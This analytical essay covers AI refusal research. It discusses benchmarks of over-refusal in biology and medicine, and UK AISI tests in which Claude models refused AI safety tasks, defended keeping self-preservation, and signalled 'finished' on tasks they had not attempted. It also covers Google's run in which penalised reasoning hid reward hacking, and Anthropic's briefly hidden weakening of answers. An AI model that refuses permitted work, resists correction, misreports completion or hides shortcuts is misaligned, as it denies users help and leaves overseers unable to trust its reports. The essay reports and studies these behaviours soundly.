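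A yes-or-no count of refusals also misses partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro fully answered 16% of the dual-use prompts and partly answered 64%, adding caveats or leaving out important parts. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of these prompts but partly answered at least a tenth. According to Weidener and colleagues, a partial answer may be anything from a complete protocol with a disclaimer to a harmless change of subject. They didn't assess how much the partial answers helped, so a model with a low J may give a lot of help or very little.

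Marshall and eight co-authors (2026) introduced the BioTIER benchmark to separate the most dangerous biological information from ordinary science. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an AI model tested on BioTIER, explains that an answer counts as a refusal if it replaces the requested information with general background or safer alternatives. BioTIER could therefore count as refusals some answers that RefusalBench would record as partial. Of the 398 requests that a model should refuse under BioTIER, 149 concern legitimate but exploitable research. The benchmark applies a policy for general users, so if a model refused a professional doing such research, the score would count that false positive as a success.

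RefusalBench is also limited to single exchanges about protein design, and no expert judged whether each refusal was warranted. Each of its three groups has just 47 prompts, each asked five times, so the 235 responses per group are not independent.

### Refusals by filters and refusals by reasoning

Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher with a Claude model than with other companies' models, after allowing for the task and the target. There were only four Claude models, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 6 to 78. The country a model came from made no detectable difference.

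The researchers attribute the gap to Anthropic's "access path", meaning the model together with any filters the company runs before or after it. One of their reasons is that 99.8% of Claude's refusals were recorded under one cause, "safety policy", and they argue that case-by-case reasoning would have produced more variety. However, the study's scoring rules automatically gave that label to answers blocked by a content filter, which weakens this evidence.

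A follow-up experiment is more persuasive. The team repeated 36 of the prompts on five models under four versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. The refusal rates of the two Claude models moved by at most 6.7 percentage points, and both models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt each time. The refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro rose from 0% to 87% when the instructions told it to refuse anything doubtful. The great majority of Claude's refusals in this experiment were filter blocks. Claude's J therefore mostly measures the filter, and the model behind it might separate the same requests better or worse.

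Even when the target was an ordinary human protein, the Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme, so the filter was responding to more than the names of dangerous organisms. Stating the user's credentials didn't reduce refusals in one test, just as statements of authorisation didn't help the cyber defenders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 62% of benign prompts when the system prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher, up from 42%, though the comparison used only 12 prompts and the margins of error overlap.

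Filters can improve separation too. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Google added filter-level refusals to Gemini 3.1 Pro while the benchmark was being finalised. Refusals of dangerous requests rose by almost 30%, while refusals of benign requests did not change. SecureBio concludes that the trade-off between answering dangerous requests and refusing benign ones is "real but bounded".

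Disguised requests are a harder test. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, gave AI agents routine research tasks and red-team tasks that concealed a hazard. Its *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports refusal rates of 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks. When asked directly to do the work, models refused legitimate research more often than the constructed threats, so J was below zero. The routine tasks had openly dual-use features, while the threats were designed to look harmless, so a safeguard that reacts to resemblance will refuse more of the routine tasks. Most of the refusals came from filters, and GPT-5.5's filters alone stopped 40% of the routine tasks.

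Grok 4.6 did better. LatchBio found that a later version of it was the only model to refuse more than half of the red-team tasks and answer more than half of the routine ones. This is a low standard, since meeting it guarantees only that J is above zero. Nearly all the refusals came from the model's own reasoning. It considered what the work would produce, so it helped to neutralise toxins but refused to redesign them. This is closer to judging the help requested than the topic, but it would still fail some legitimate users, since some vaccines contain a toxin that scientists have redesigned to be harmless.

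### Ordinary medical questions

Tests that include only legitimate requests can't give a J, but they can set an upper limit on it. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5, two older Claude models and GPT-5 on standard medical test questions. Fable 5 refused 17% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, while the other three models refused almost none. Most of the questions it refused were about basic science, such as how a receptor works.

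Fable 5 refused 99.4% of 1,122 requests to suggest diagnoses for rare-disease cases from a list of symptoms. Even if it refused every dangerous request, its J with these cases as the legitimate requests would be at most 0.006. It refused almost every case of inherited metabolic disorders in children but answered some cases of autoimmune disease in adults. Okonkwo and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including the length of the symptom list and any mention of early death, but didn't find the cause.

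These results came out in July 2026, before Anthropic revised the biology classifier and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Even so, when LatchBio tested the later Fable 5.1, the model refused all of the company's long, multi-step biology tasks and nearly all the tasks on developing treatments.

### Hazard analysis by language models

None of these biology tests includes requests for a fault tree or a HAZOP study. Separate research covers those, mostly to evaluate the quality of the results. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) describes an early experiment in which an analyst discussed possible causes of hazards with a model in a chat. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT for STPA of a car's emergency brake and of a system for managing electricity demand, and concluded that its work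 may be too unreliable to use without human intervention. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) still found weaknesses in STPA by both ChatGPT and Gemini.

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested four models by giving each the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments and asking for a complete HAZOP worksheet. The worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one that experts had prepared, but only 19% to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which at most about 13 would have been valid. The models also relied heavily on procedural safeguards, such as telling operators to check something, where an engineer might add a valve or an alarm. The study used models of the GPT-4o generation, and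 newer ones may do better.

The most detailed recent test concerns cars. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses by certified engineers, all about a vehicle that drives forward when it shouldn't, and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. Each model read a description of the traffic situation and had to identify what accident could follow and who might be hurt, then rate the severity of the harm, how often the situation arises, and how easily people could avoid the accident. An international standard combines the three ratings into a safety level, which determines how strict the design requirements are.

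The models were very good at naming the people at risk and poor at the ratings. The best score for the safety level was 0.261, on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare levels count as much as common ones. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The experts thought the driver could avoid a collision fairly easily, but the model rated the collision as the hardest kind to avoid, which raised the safety level from B to D, the strictest. Setting the level too low is more dangerous. With worked examples in the prompt, the models classified 15% of the cases that needed a safety level as not needing one, and this rose to 41% when they also had to write out their reasoning first.

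Researchers have tried most of the other methods too. *From Documents to Database* (2025) uses language models to extract the failure modes of industrial equipment for FMEA. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) tests how well models reason about 126 fault trees, which average 140 entries each. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a tool that generates hypothetical aircraft accidents on request, based on incident reports collected by NASA. A user can ask it, for example, how an airliner could be damaged on its final approach in clear weather.

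### How often safeguards interrupt this work

These studies report problems with quality, and their findings don't include refusals or filter blocks, so models evidently do a lot of hazard analysis without interference from safeguards. But nobody appears to have measured how often safeguards do interrupt it.

Wu and colleagues' scores give a rough upper limit on how often the models they tested refused. With worked examples in the prompt, the lowest average score for naming the people at risk was 0.956 out of 1. If refusals scored 0, as seems likely, and were included in the average, no model refused more than about 4.4% of these cases. In the version with written reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.680, which raises its limit to about 32%.

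This is reassuring, but it covers only nine models and one kind of car fault. None of the nine was a Claude model, and Claude's filters were among the strictest in the biology tests. A car that lurches forward also has little in common with biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where developers concentrate their classifiers. A HAZOP study of a plant that makes toxic gas, or an STPA of its control computers, would be much closer to those subjects. Researchers whose first choice of model kept refusing may also have switched to another without mentioning it.

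Quality scores can also hide blocked requests. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a test made of puzzles hidden in stories, a content filter blocked 585 of Claude Fable 5.1's 600 attempts. The 14 answers that got through scored between 0.91 and 1.00. If the test had counted blocks as wrong answers, one of the most capable models would have appeared to be among the worst.

Two studies from November 2026 are closer to engineering. *Non-Functional Requirements to Hyperparameter Translation for Quantum Software via LLMs* (2026) had models turn written software requirements into settings for quantum programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned nothing usable for 13 of 540 requirements, apparently because it refused. It failed on 26% of the 50 requirements with a hazardous theme, such as the spread of volcanic ash or the design of antiviral molecules, and on none of the other 490, although the task was the same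 throughout. Most of the other models handled at least 10 of those 13 requirements.

The other, *SayDo* (2026), tests models that control simulated robots in homes and laboratories. A safety filter cut off Claude Fable 5.2 at least once in 42 of 340 laboratory episodes (12%). All 42 episodes came from two tasks. One involved a plan that would have mixed bleach with hydrochloric acid, which produces chlorine gas, so a block there may have prevented a simulated accident. A safety engineer would have to describe the same mixture to warn against it, and the study doesn't show how the filter would treat that warning.

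Measuring this directly would take fairly little work. A tester could request the same analysis for a bakery, a chemical plant and a power station, changing only the facility, much as RefusalBench changes only the protein. The tester would record refusals, filter blocks, fallbacks and partial answers separately. If 300 such requests went through without a block, the true block rate would probably be below 1%. To calculate J, the tester would also need requests that do seek help with sabotage, and engineers who know the plant well enough to identify them.

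## When AI models refused to help with AI safety research

The evidence of refusals is more direct for research on the safety of AI itself. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported in *Investigating models for misalignment* that two Anthropic models frequently refused to help with some of this research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests in detail.

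These refusals came from the models themselves, not from restrictions a developer had placed on its product. Some of the reasons the models gave suggest that they understood what the research was for and disagreed with it. If a model refuses for that reason, getting better at distinguishing descriptions of harm from attempts to cause it wouldn't make the model more helpful.

### A research assistant in a simulated AI company

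The institute was looking for sabotage. AI companies increasingly use models to help build other models, and a model that secretly did safety research badly could make its successors more dangerous. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but many refusals.

Each model played a research assistant inside a leading AI company. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran the simulation as the evaluator, writing the messages from the assistant's human colleague and making up the results when the assistant opened a file or ran a program. In every scenario, the assistant had to monitor, improve or change the behaviour of an AI model. The scenarios varied in four ways.

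| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Motivation | A safety-relevant aim, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or a general one, such as improving its mathematics |
| Activity | For example, writing artificial training data, summarising experiments, or choosing monitors to flag real traffic |
| Threat of replacement | The research concerns the assistant's own model, or a different one |
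| Autonomy | The assistant works with a user, or alone |

Other safety-relevant aims included changing a model's views on particular issues and reducing false whistleblowing, where a model reports wrongdoing that hasn't happened.

This design let the researchers change one factor at a time. For example, they could run a self-preservation scenario once with the assistant's own model as the subject and once with another model. If the assistant refused less often in the second version, the threat of replacement had probably contributed to its refusals in the first.

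A refusal rate also depends on how one counts refusals, because the evaluator could rewind a conversation to an earlier point and try again, and often did so after a refusal. If an assistant refuses at first but helps after a rewind, counting only the last attempt gives no refusals, counting a refusal on any attempt gives one, and averaging the attempts gives half of one. Souly and colleagues defined each of the three measures separately.

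### Which tasks the models refused

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused safety-relevant tasks. They also refused some general tasks, but at a much lower rate. The older Opus 4.1 refused far less often than either, and OpenAI's GPT-5 showed no similar pattern.

The motivation for the research accounted for most of the difference in refusals. The threat of replacement made no difference overall, so the models refused to work on themselves about as often as they refused to work on another model. Souly and colleagues point out that this comparison is weakened because an assistant asked to improve a different model could still suspect that the other model would replace it, so the versions without a threat may have contained some threat after all. Refusals also varied by aim and activity, but in no clear pattern.

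The results don't show how often a typical safety researcher would meet a refusal, because Souly and colleagues chose the safety-relevant aims to provoke unusual behaviour, based on how earlier versions of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had behaved. This choice may also exaggerate the gap between these two models and the others, since nobody had looked for topics that GPT-5 might refuse.

The evaluator also caused some of the refusals. It was instructed to find misbehaviour, and it sometimes made a harmless task more troubling than the researchers intended. In one case, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training models to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice, and assistants sometimes refused the altered task. When the researchers removed the instruction to find misbehaviour, Sonnet 4.5 refused fewer general tasks, but the Opus 4.5 preview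 refused slightly more.

The models may also have refused because they treated the requests as possible tests. Souly and colleagues ran them with and without written reasoning, the text that some models produce before they answer. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases with reasoning and 26.5% without, and the Opus 4.5 preview did so in 17.1% and 12.7%. Both these mentions and refusals were more common in the safety-relevant scenarios.

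But suspicion only partly explains the refusals. The threat of replacement generally made the Opus 4.5 preview more suspicious but didn't raise refusals overall. The preview also refused frequently even though it mentioned tests only about half as often as Sonnet 4.5.

### The reasons the models gave

The models sometimes objected to the aim of the research. When they did, they often argued that self-preservation is valid in certain circumstances and worth keeping, or that a model should be able to report wrongdoing when it thinks this is appropriate.

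The models also objected to their own part in the work. When asked to help train themselves, they sometimes replied that an AI system shouldn't do this and that the work needed human approval and oversight. At other times they objected that the change was too broad. They were reluctant to directly alter models already in use, or the data for training them, and sometimes offered recommendations but left the change itself to people at Anthropic.

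Confusion over vocabulary can't easily explain all of this behavior. It explains why a model would refuse to say how to kill a Python process. But a model that defends self-preservation has correctly understood that the research would reduce it. And when a model gives advice on a change but won't make it, the refusal has little to do with alarming words, since both tasks would involve the same words.

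The effect of motivation is weaker further evidence than it appears, because changing the aim of a request also changes its words, even when the researchers keep the activity the same. "Self-preservation" appears in one kind of request and not in a request about mathematics, so a model that had merely learned to react to such terms would produce a similar pattern.

The reasons the models gave may also not always have been the real ones. If unease about training themselves had caused many of the refusals, the models should have refused less often when the research concerned another model, but overall they didn't. They may have found a different objection when this one didn't apply, or decided to refuse on other grounds and explained the refusal afterwards. Souly and colleagues identified the reasons by reading transcripts, which can show what a model wrote but not what caused it to refuse.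 Zhao and colleagues had already found that a model can refuse a request that it represents internally as harmless.

The Opus 4.5 preview refused slightly less often when it reasoned in writing. In some transcripts it considered refusing, then decided that it was overthinking the wider implications and should just do the task. In those cases, it seems to have reacted at first to the request's resemblance to harmful intent, then corrected itself on reflection. Sonnet 4.5 did not show this pattern, and reasoning had little effect on how often it refused. The refusals were probably a mix of real disagreement and reflex.

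A tester could try to distinguish between the two explanations by keeping the subject of a request the same and changing what the researcher wants. Here is what each explanation would predict for three requests about self-preservation.

| Cause of refusal | Reduce it in a model | Strengthen it in a model | Explain how researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the subject | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
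| Unease about changing models | Refuses | Refuses | Helps |
| Belief that models should keep it | Refuses | Helps | Helps |

Some of the objections were reasonable. A colleague who wants to change the training data of a model in public use may be exceeding her authority, and a human assistant might well ask who approved the change. Proof of her identity and her employer's approval could resolve the concern.

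Such proof would not help if a model objects to the aim of the research. A model that thinks self-preservation is worth protecting has as much reason to refuse a verified Anthropic researcher as a stranger. This is awkward for a developer, because researchers who want to correct a model's values would be relying on help from a model that holds those values.

### Two refusals outside the simulation

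The institute's staff encountered the same behaviour twice in their own work. In one case, someone used a chat window to ask Sonnet 4.5 for help formatting text that included descriptions of the study's scenarios. The model refused, although formatting a text doesn't require approving of what it describes. It said it didn't want to assist with research involving deception or measuring harmful capabilities.

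This case is closer to confusing use with mention than the objections to research aims were, because the text described deception so that the researchers could test for it. The model's explanation refers to the research and not just to the words, but it treats measuring a harmful capability as something to avoid, even though testers measure it to find out whether a model is dangerous.

In the other case, a researcher wanted Claude Code to edit transcripts automatically so that models would report being in real use even during a test. Sonnet 4.5 objected that this would mislead models about their situation and harm the integrity of evaluations. It agreed to help once the researcher explained in writing why the work was important, but the Opus 4.5 preview refused even with the explanation.

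That objection is easier to sympathise with, because altering transcripts to mislead a model about its situation would be bad practice in many projects. The model had to identify this project as an exception.

Souly and colleagues call such cases rare. Neither the two anecdotes nor the small 2025 test of the phrase "for AI safety research" is enough to estimate how often they occur. But the anecdotes show that the behaviour wasn't just a product of the simulation, because the people asking were doing their jobs and no evaluator was trying to provoke a refusal.

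### Refusals that looked like finished work

The staff at least knew that the model had refused. In the simulation's autonomous runs, the assistant worked alone and had a tool for signalling that it had finished. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often used this tool without attempting the task.

This may not have been an attempt to deceive. If an assistant stopped working without using the tool, it received an automatic notification to continue. Using the tool ended this loop, and the setup doesn't seem to have included a separate way to decline. The model may sometimes have used "finished" to mean only that it had nothing more to do. In some runs, the assistant reconsidered whether the task was harmful and did it after all.

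An organisation that relied on the signal would be misled, whatever the model meant by it. Suppose a company has an agent summarise 200 safety experiments overnight, and the agent objects to 30 of them but marks all 200 as complete. If a researcher checks ten at random the next morning, she has about a 19% chance of seeing none of the 30.

The gaps would also be concentrated in the research the agent objected to. If it objected to research on self-preservation, the researcher could end up with good coverage of everything except the behaviour that most needed attention. An open refusal would have delayed her, but she would have known to do the work herself or give it to another model.

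Tests can also easily miss this kind of refusal. A search for stock phrases, like the one Campbell and colleagues used, would find nothing if the model only signalled that it had finished. Souly and colleagues had another model judge whether the assistant had attempted the task, which is a better method because the judgment is based on the work.

### What later models did

The refusals almost disappeared in UK AISI's next round of tests, reported in April 2026. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which models had to complete a whole research task alone. Pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 refused almost none of the safety-related tasks.

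The institute calls this an improvement over earlier models. Its two rounds weren't a controlled comparison, because it revised and expanded the scenarios after the first round and ran all of them without a user in the second. But the first round also included autonomous runs, and the drop from frequent refusals to almost none is probably too large for the new scenarios alone to explain.

The institute designed these tasks as legitimate research, so the result can't show whether the models have become better at telling good requests from bad ones. A model that never refused requests related to AI research would get the same score. To tell the difference, a tester would need to add requests that a model should refuse, such as one from an employee who wants to weaken a model's safeguards without permission.

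An improvement on one subject also doesn't carry over to others. Opus 4.7 refused most of the benign protein-design requests in RefusalBench, probably because of filters around the model. Even if a developer trained the model itself never to refuse such requests, the filters could still block a biologist's question.

Another difficulty is that models can recognise tests. According to UK AISI, every model in the new round could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked to. This could raise or lower refusal rates, since a model might refuse because it suspects a trap, or help because it believes nothing real depends on the task.

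Newer models seem to act on such suspicions more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's own audits, in which an investigator examines a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, these states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that information, it is hard to translate a low refusal rate in a test into a rate for real work.

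Anthropic has tracked these refusals, and a system card from early 2026 includes a section on "Refusal to assist with AI safety R&D". Outside checks have become less certain. In September 2026, Kelly reported that the UK safety testing body had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

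### Training a model not to mention misconduct

Souly and colleagues learned why models refused largely from what the models wrote. This works only if a model's writing fairly reflects its behavior, and training can change one without the other. A model that no longer voices an objection may have stopped objecting or learned not to say so. There is no evidence that Anthropic trained its newer models to hide objections, but an accident at Google shows how a model's writing can stop matching its behavior.

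The accident involved reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. For example, a model might write code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Developers can penalise such shortcuts when they detect them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too.

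This could go wrong. In a made-up example, a model gains 1 extra point by taking a shortcut but loses 2 points if the grader notices. The grader notices 90% of the shortcuts that the model mentions in its reasoning and 30% of those it doesn't.

average gain from a shortcut it mentions = 1 − (0.9 × 2) = −0.8

average gain from a shortcut it keeps quiet about = 1 − (0.3 × 2) = +0.4

The model scores higher by working honestly than by taking a shortcut openly, but it scores highest by taking the shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning. Training makes whatever scores well more likely, so the model can gradually stop mentioning shortcuts without planning to deceive. If the grader can't see the reasoning, it detects 30% of shortcuts whether or not the model mentions them there, so the model gains nothing by leaving them out.

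According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of the run, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also quotes the report's finding that features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.

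If that 26% reflects a real rise in shortcuts, there were 126 at the end of the run for every 100 at the start.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled. Those it did mention would have fallen by only about 10%, much less than the 61% fall in hacking-related terms, perhaps because it discussed each one more briefly or in blander language. Anyone judging the model by its vocabulary would have thought its behaviour was improving when it was getting worse.

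Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. There, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about shortcuts. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which models may learn in training anyway. The run was also small and wasn't part of any model that Google released.

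Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. When a model openly describes a shortcut, the people supervising it know where to look. Punishing the model for the description removes that warning and can leave the problem in place.

Something similar could happen to safety documents if training taught a model to avoid describing explicitly how equipment fails. Asked for a fault tree, the model might write "relief valve performance degraded" where an engineer needs "relief valve sticks shut". The failure would sound less serious, but the valve would be just as likely to stick, and the designer might leave out an alarm that the plant needed.

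Google's result is only indirect evidence for this. Its model was writing about its own misconduct, and it could avoid a penalty and keep the benefit of the shortcut by saying less. A model that drafts a fault tree is describing a machine's failures and has no misconduct of its own to conceal. Refusal training also differs in that it usually doesn't penalise a model's private reasoning.

The comparison with the engineer is even looser, because a blocked request doesn't retrain her. She may use another model, write the analysis by hand, or describe the hazard more vaguely next time, and Google's experiment doesn't indicate which she would choose.

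## How product restrictions affected outside safety researchers

Sonnet 4.5's refusal to help UK AISI's staff came from the model, but in June 2026 Anthropic itself decided that Claude Fable 5 should give less help with one kind of AI research. At first, the company didn't plan to tell users when this happened. It aimed the restriction at rival developers, but AI safety researchers outside the big companies often do technically similar work.

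### Three days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June with a 319-page system card. The launch announcement listed three areas in which classifiers would pass a request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and inform the user. These were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). A fourth restriction appeared only in the system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a critical essay published the next day, quotes the passage in full.

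The restriction covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective without notifying the user.

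Anthropic named three techniques for this. Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads. A steering vector is a pattern of numbers that a developer adds to the model's internal state to push its output in some direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts only a small set of the model's parameters. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

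Those shares are tiny, but the effect on the affected organisations could have been large. If every organisation sent the same number of requests and only 0.1% of organisations were affected, the restriction would apply to 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If those organisations sent 3% of all traffic, it would apply to 1% (0.03 ÷ 3). Anthropic didn't publish enough information to show which figure is closer.

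Protests began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes open-source researchers, a former White House adviser and a former Anthropic employee. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) brought the passage to readers of Willison's programming blog. On Wednesday, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company promised that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 and that users would see this every time. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

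Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. The next day the US export controls took Fable 5 off the market, so the hidden version ran for about three days at most. People argued about it mainly from what Anthropic had written, since few had time to learn how it worked in practice.

### Why Anthropic restricted the work and hid it

Anthropic was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. According to Futurism, Anthropic had published a report days earlier on AI systems that build their successors, which it thought might make humans more likely to lose control.

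Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. But terms mostly restrain companies that intend to follow them. Anthropic was more worried about companies that don't, and a technical restriction doesn't rely on their cooperation.

Anthropic hid the safeguard for a different reason, saying in its statement that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower, with very few false positives, and the company could release the model sooner. Users can learn something from a notice about which requests are blocked, so a developer who shows one needs a wider safety margin around the requests it wants to stop.

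*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* accepts that hidden measures are probably harder to get around, but asks why Anthropic didn't use them for cybersecurity, where misuse seems more dangerous. One possible answer is that a defender might ask for a check of her hospital's software, receive a deliberately weak one, and conclude that the software was safe. Researchers who rely on a model's work face a similar problem.

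Here is the trade-off with invented numbers for 1,000 safety researchers.

| | Hidden and narrow | Visible and wide |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly restricted | 10 | 50 |
| Know that they are restricted | 0 | 50 |
| Know that they aren't | 0 | 950 |

The hidden safeguard makes a fifth as many mistakes, but all 1,000 researchers have to wonder whether they are among the ten it wrongly affects. The false positive rate doesn't measure the effect of that uncertainty, which would be small for someone drafting emails and much larger for someone whose conclusions depend on whether the code was as good as the model could make it.

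### Errors that nobody can see

The critics doubted that the restriction would leave safety research unaffected. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that much of this research is close to the restricted area, including safety training and interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally. Its author asked many friends in the field, and almost none could work out whether their projects would trigger the safeguard. These friends became very reluctant to use Fable 5 at all.

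Lu and colleagues reduced over-refusal by adding a step before refusal training, so anyone repeating their work has to write training code. Their models were small and far from the frontier, but code for training a small model can look much like code for training a large one.

Hidden weakening of the model's help could also distort results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher tests 100 safety techniques, of which 30 work, and never mistakes a useless technique for a working one. With the model's full help she recognises 24 of the 30, and with weakened help only 12.

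| | Full help | Weakened help |
|---|---|---|
| Working techniques she finds | 24 | 12 |
| Working techniques she misses | 6 | 18 |
| All negative results | 76 | 88 |
| Share of negative results that are wrong | 8% | 20% |

If she knew the help had been weakened, she could repeat the experiments with another model. Otherwise, she would give up on 18 techniques that work and might publish the failures, which could discourage others from trying them.

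Anthropic's development work suggests that weakening a model can have side effects. In the revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of distress in the model. The released version didn't increase those signs, which is some reassurance about the model's welfare but little evidence about the quality of a user's code.

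Users also can't report an error they don't know about. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* says earlier complaints helped make Anthropic's classifiers more precise, and warns that a hidden safeguard could lose this feedback or gradually widen without outsiders noticing. After the reversal, a commenter on the essay described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a machine learning paper. Opus 4.8 did the work well enough that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told. This supports the critics' point about detection, but also suggests that the restriction did little harm in that case.

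Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, considered the secrecy itself a safety problem. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". Safety researchers already worry about models that secretly do poor work, and UK AISI had tested Claude models for this. Anthropic's system card also discusses the risk that a misaligned model could undermine research at other AI developers. If a company secretly weakens some answers, a user who gets a suspiciously bad one must also rule out the company's interference before blaming the model.

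The comparison has limits because a scheming model would disclose nothing, while Anthropic did disclose the policy, though deep in a long document and not in the launch announcement. The company also said the interventions should change little except the model's effectiveness at frontier development, but individual users had no way to check this. The analysis *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* considers the restriction on frontier development legitimate, even if Anthropic's motive was partly competitive, but still calls the hidden version a serious mistake.

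### A mistaken classifier or a deliberate policy

Once the restriction was visible, researchers could at least tell when they were blocked. Lambert wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that he could now easily test Fable 5 in his work and see whether it was restricting him. But he couldn't tell from the notice whether the classifier had made a mistake or applied the policy correctly.

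A commenter on his article reported that a classifier had flagged their question about why so little work had followed a 2012 paper on hierarchical reinforcement learning, a method that breaks a long task into smaller ones. This looks like a mistake, because the question was about the history of a research idea, not about building a training pipeline. However, this is one user's account, and it doesn't identify the classifier.

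The policy could also block safety work even when applied correctly. A researcher might want to keep a large new model from learning dangerous biology by removing it from the training data. She would need help with a pretraining pipeline, which is the first item on Anthropic's list of examples.

| Request | Why Fable 5 might not answer | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why few people followed up an old paper | The classifier mistakes the topic | Better training examples |
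| Remove dangerous material from a frontier model's pretraining data | The policy covers this work | An exemption or a new policy |
| Train a small open model to over-refuse less | The work resembles frontier development | Clearer rules, then better examples |

Anthropic could fix the first problem without fixing the second. A more accurate classifier might even block more safety research of the second kind, because it would detect pretraining work that the old one missed.

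The list of topics is also broader than the policy's purpose. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping developers with weak safeguards, but according to its revised system card, the classifiers trigger on "topics". A careful university group and a careless company can ask for the same code. Blocking the university group would follow the rules but would not slow the company.

Anthropic's consumer terms are even less clear. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes a clause that forbids developing competing products, "including to develop or train" any machine learning model. Read literally, that might cover a student's spam filter. The system card was much more specific. In it, Anthropic wrote that the classifiers shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research. The revised section gives no replacement for the 0.03% figure, although Anthropic had warned that users might see more false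 positives from the visible version.

### Inside and outside the company

Anthropic's employees could use the same underlying model for their research. The system card's examples of internal work with Mythos 5 include investigating a new steering direction, translating prompts for safety evaluations and strengthening an evaluation pipeline. Outside researchers with similar projects had to use Fable 5, and any request that a classifier flagged went to Opus 4.8 instead.

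How much a researcher lost when Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 depended on the task. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, Fable 5 scored 80% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, another coding test, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. Routine code might therefore be almost as good after a fallback, while a difficult experiment could fail more often. Neither test measures safety research directly.

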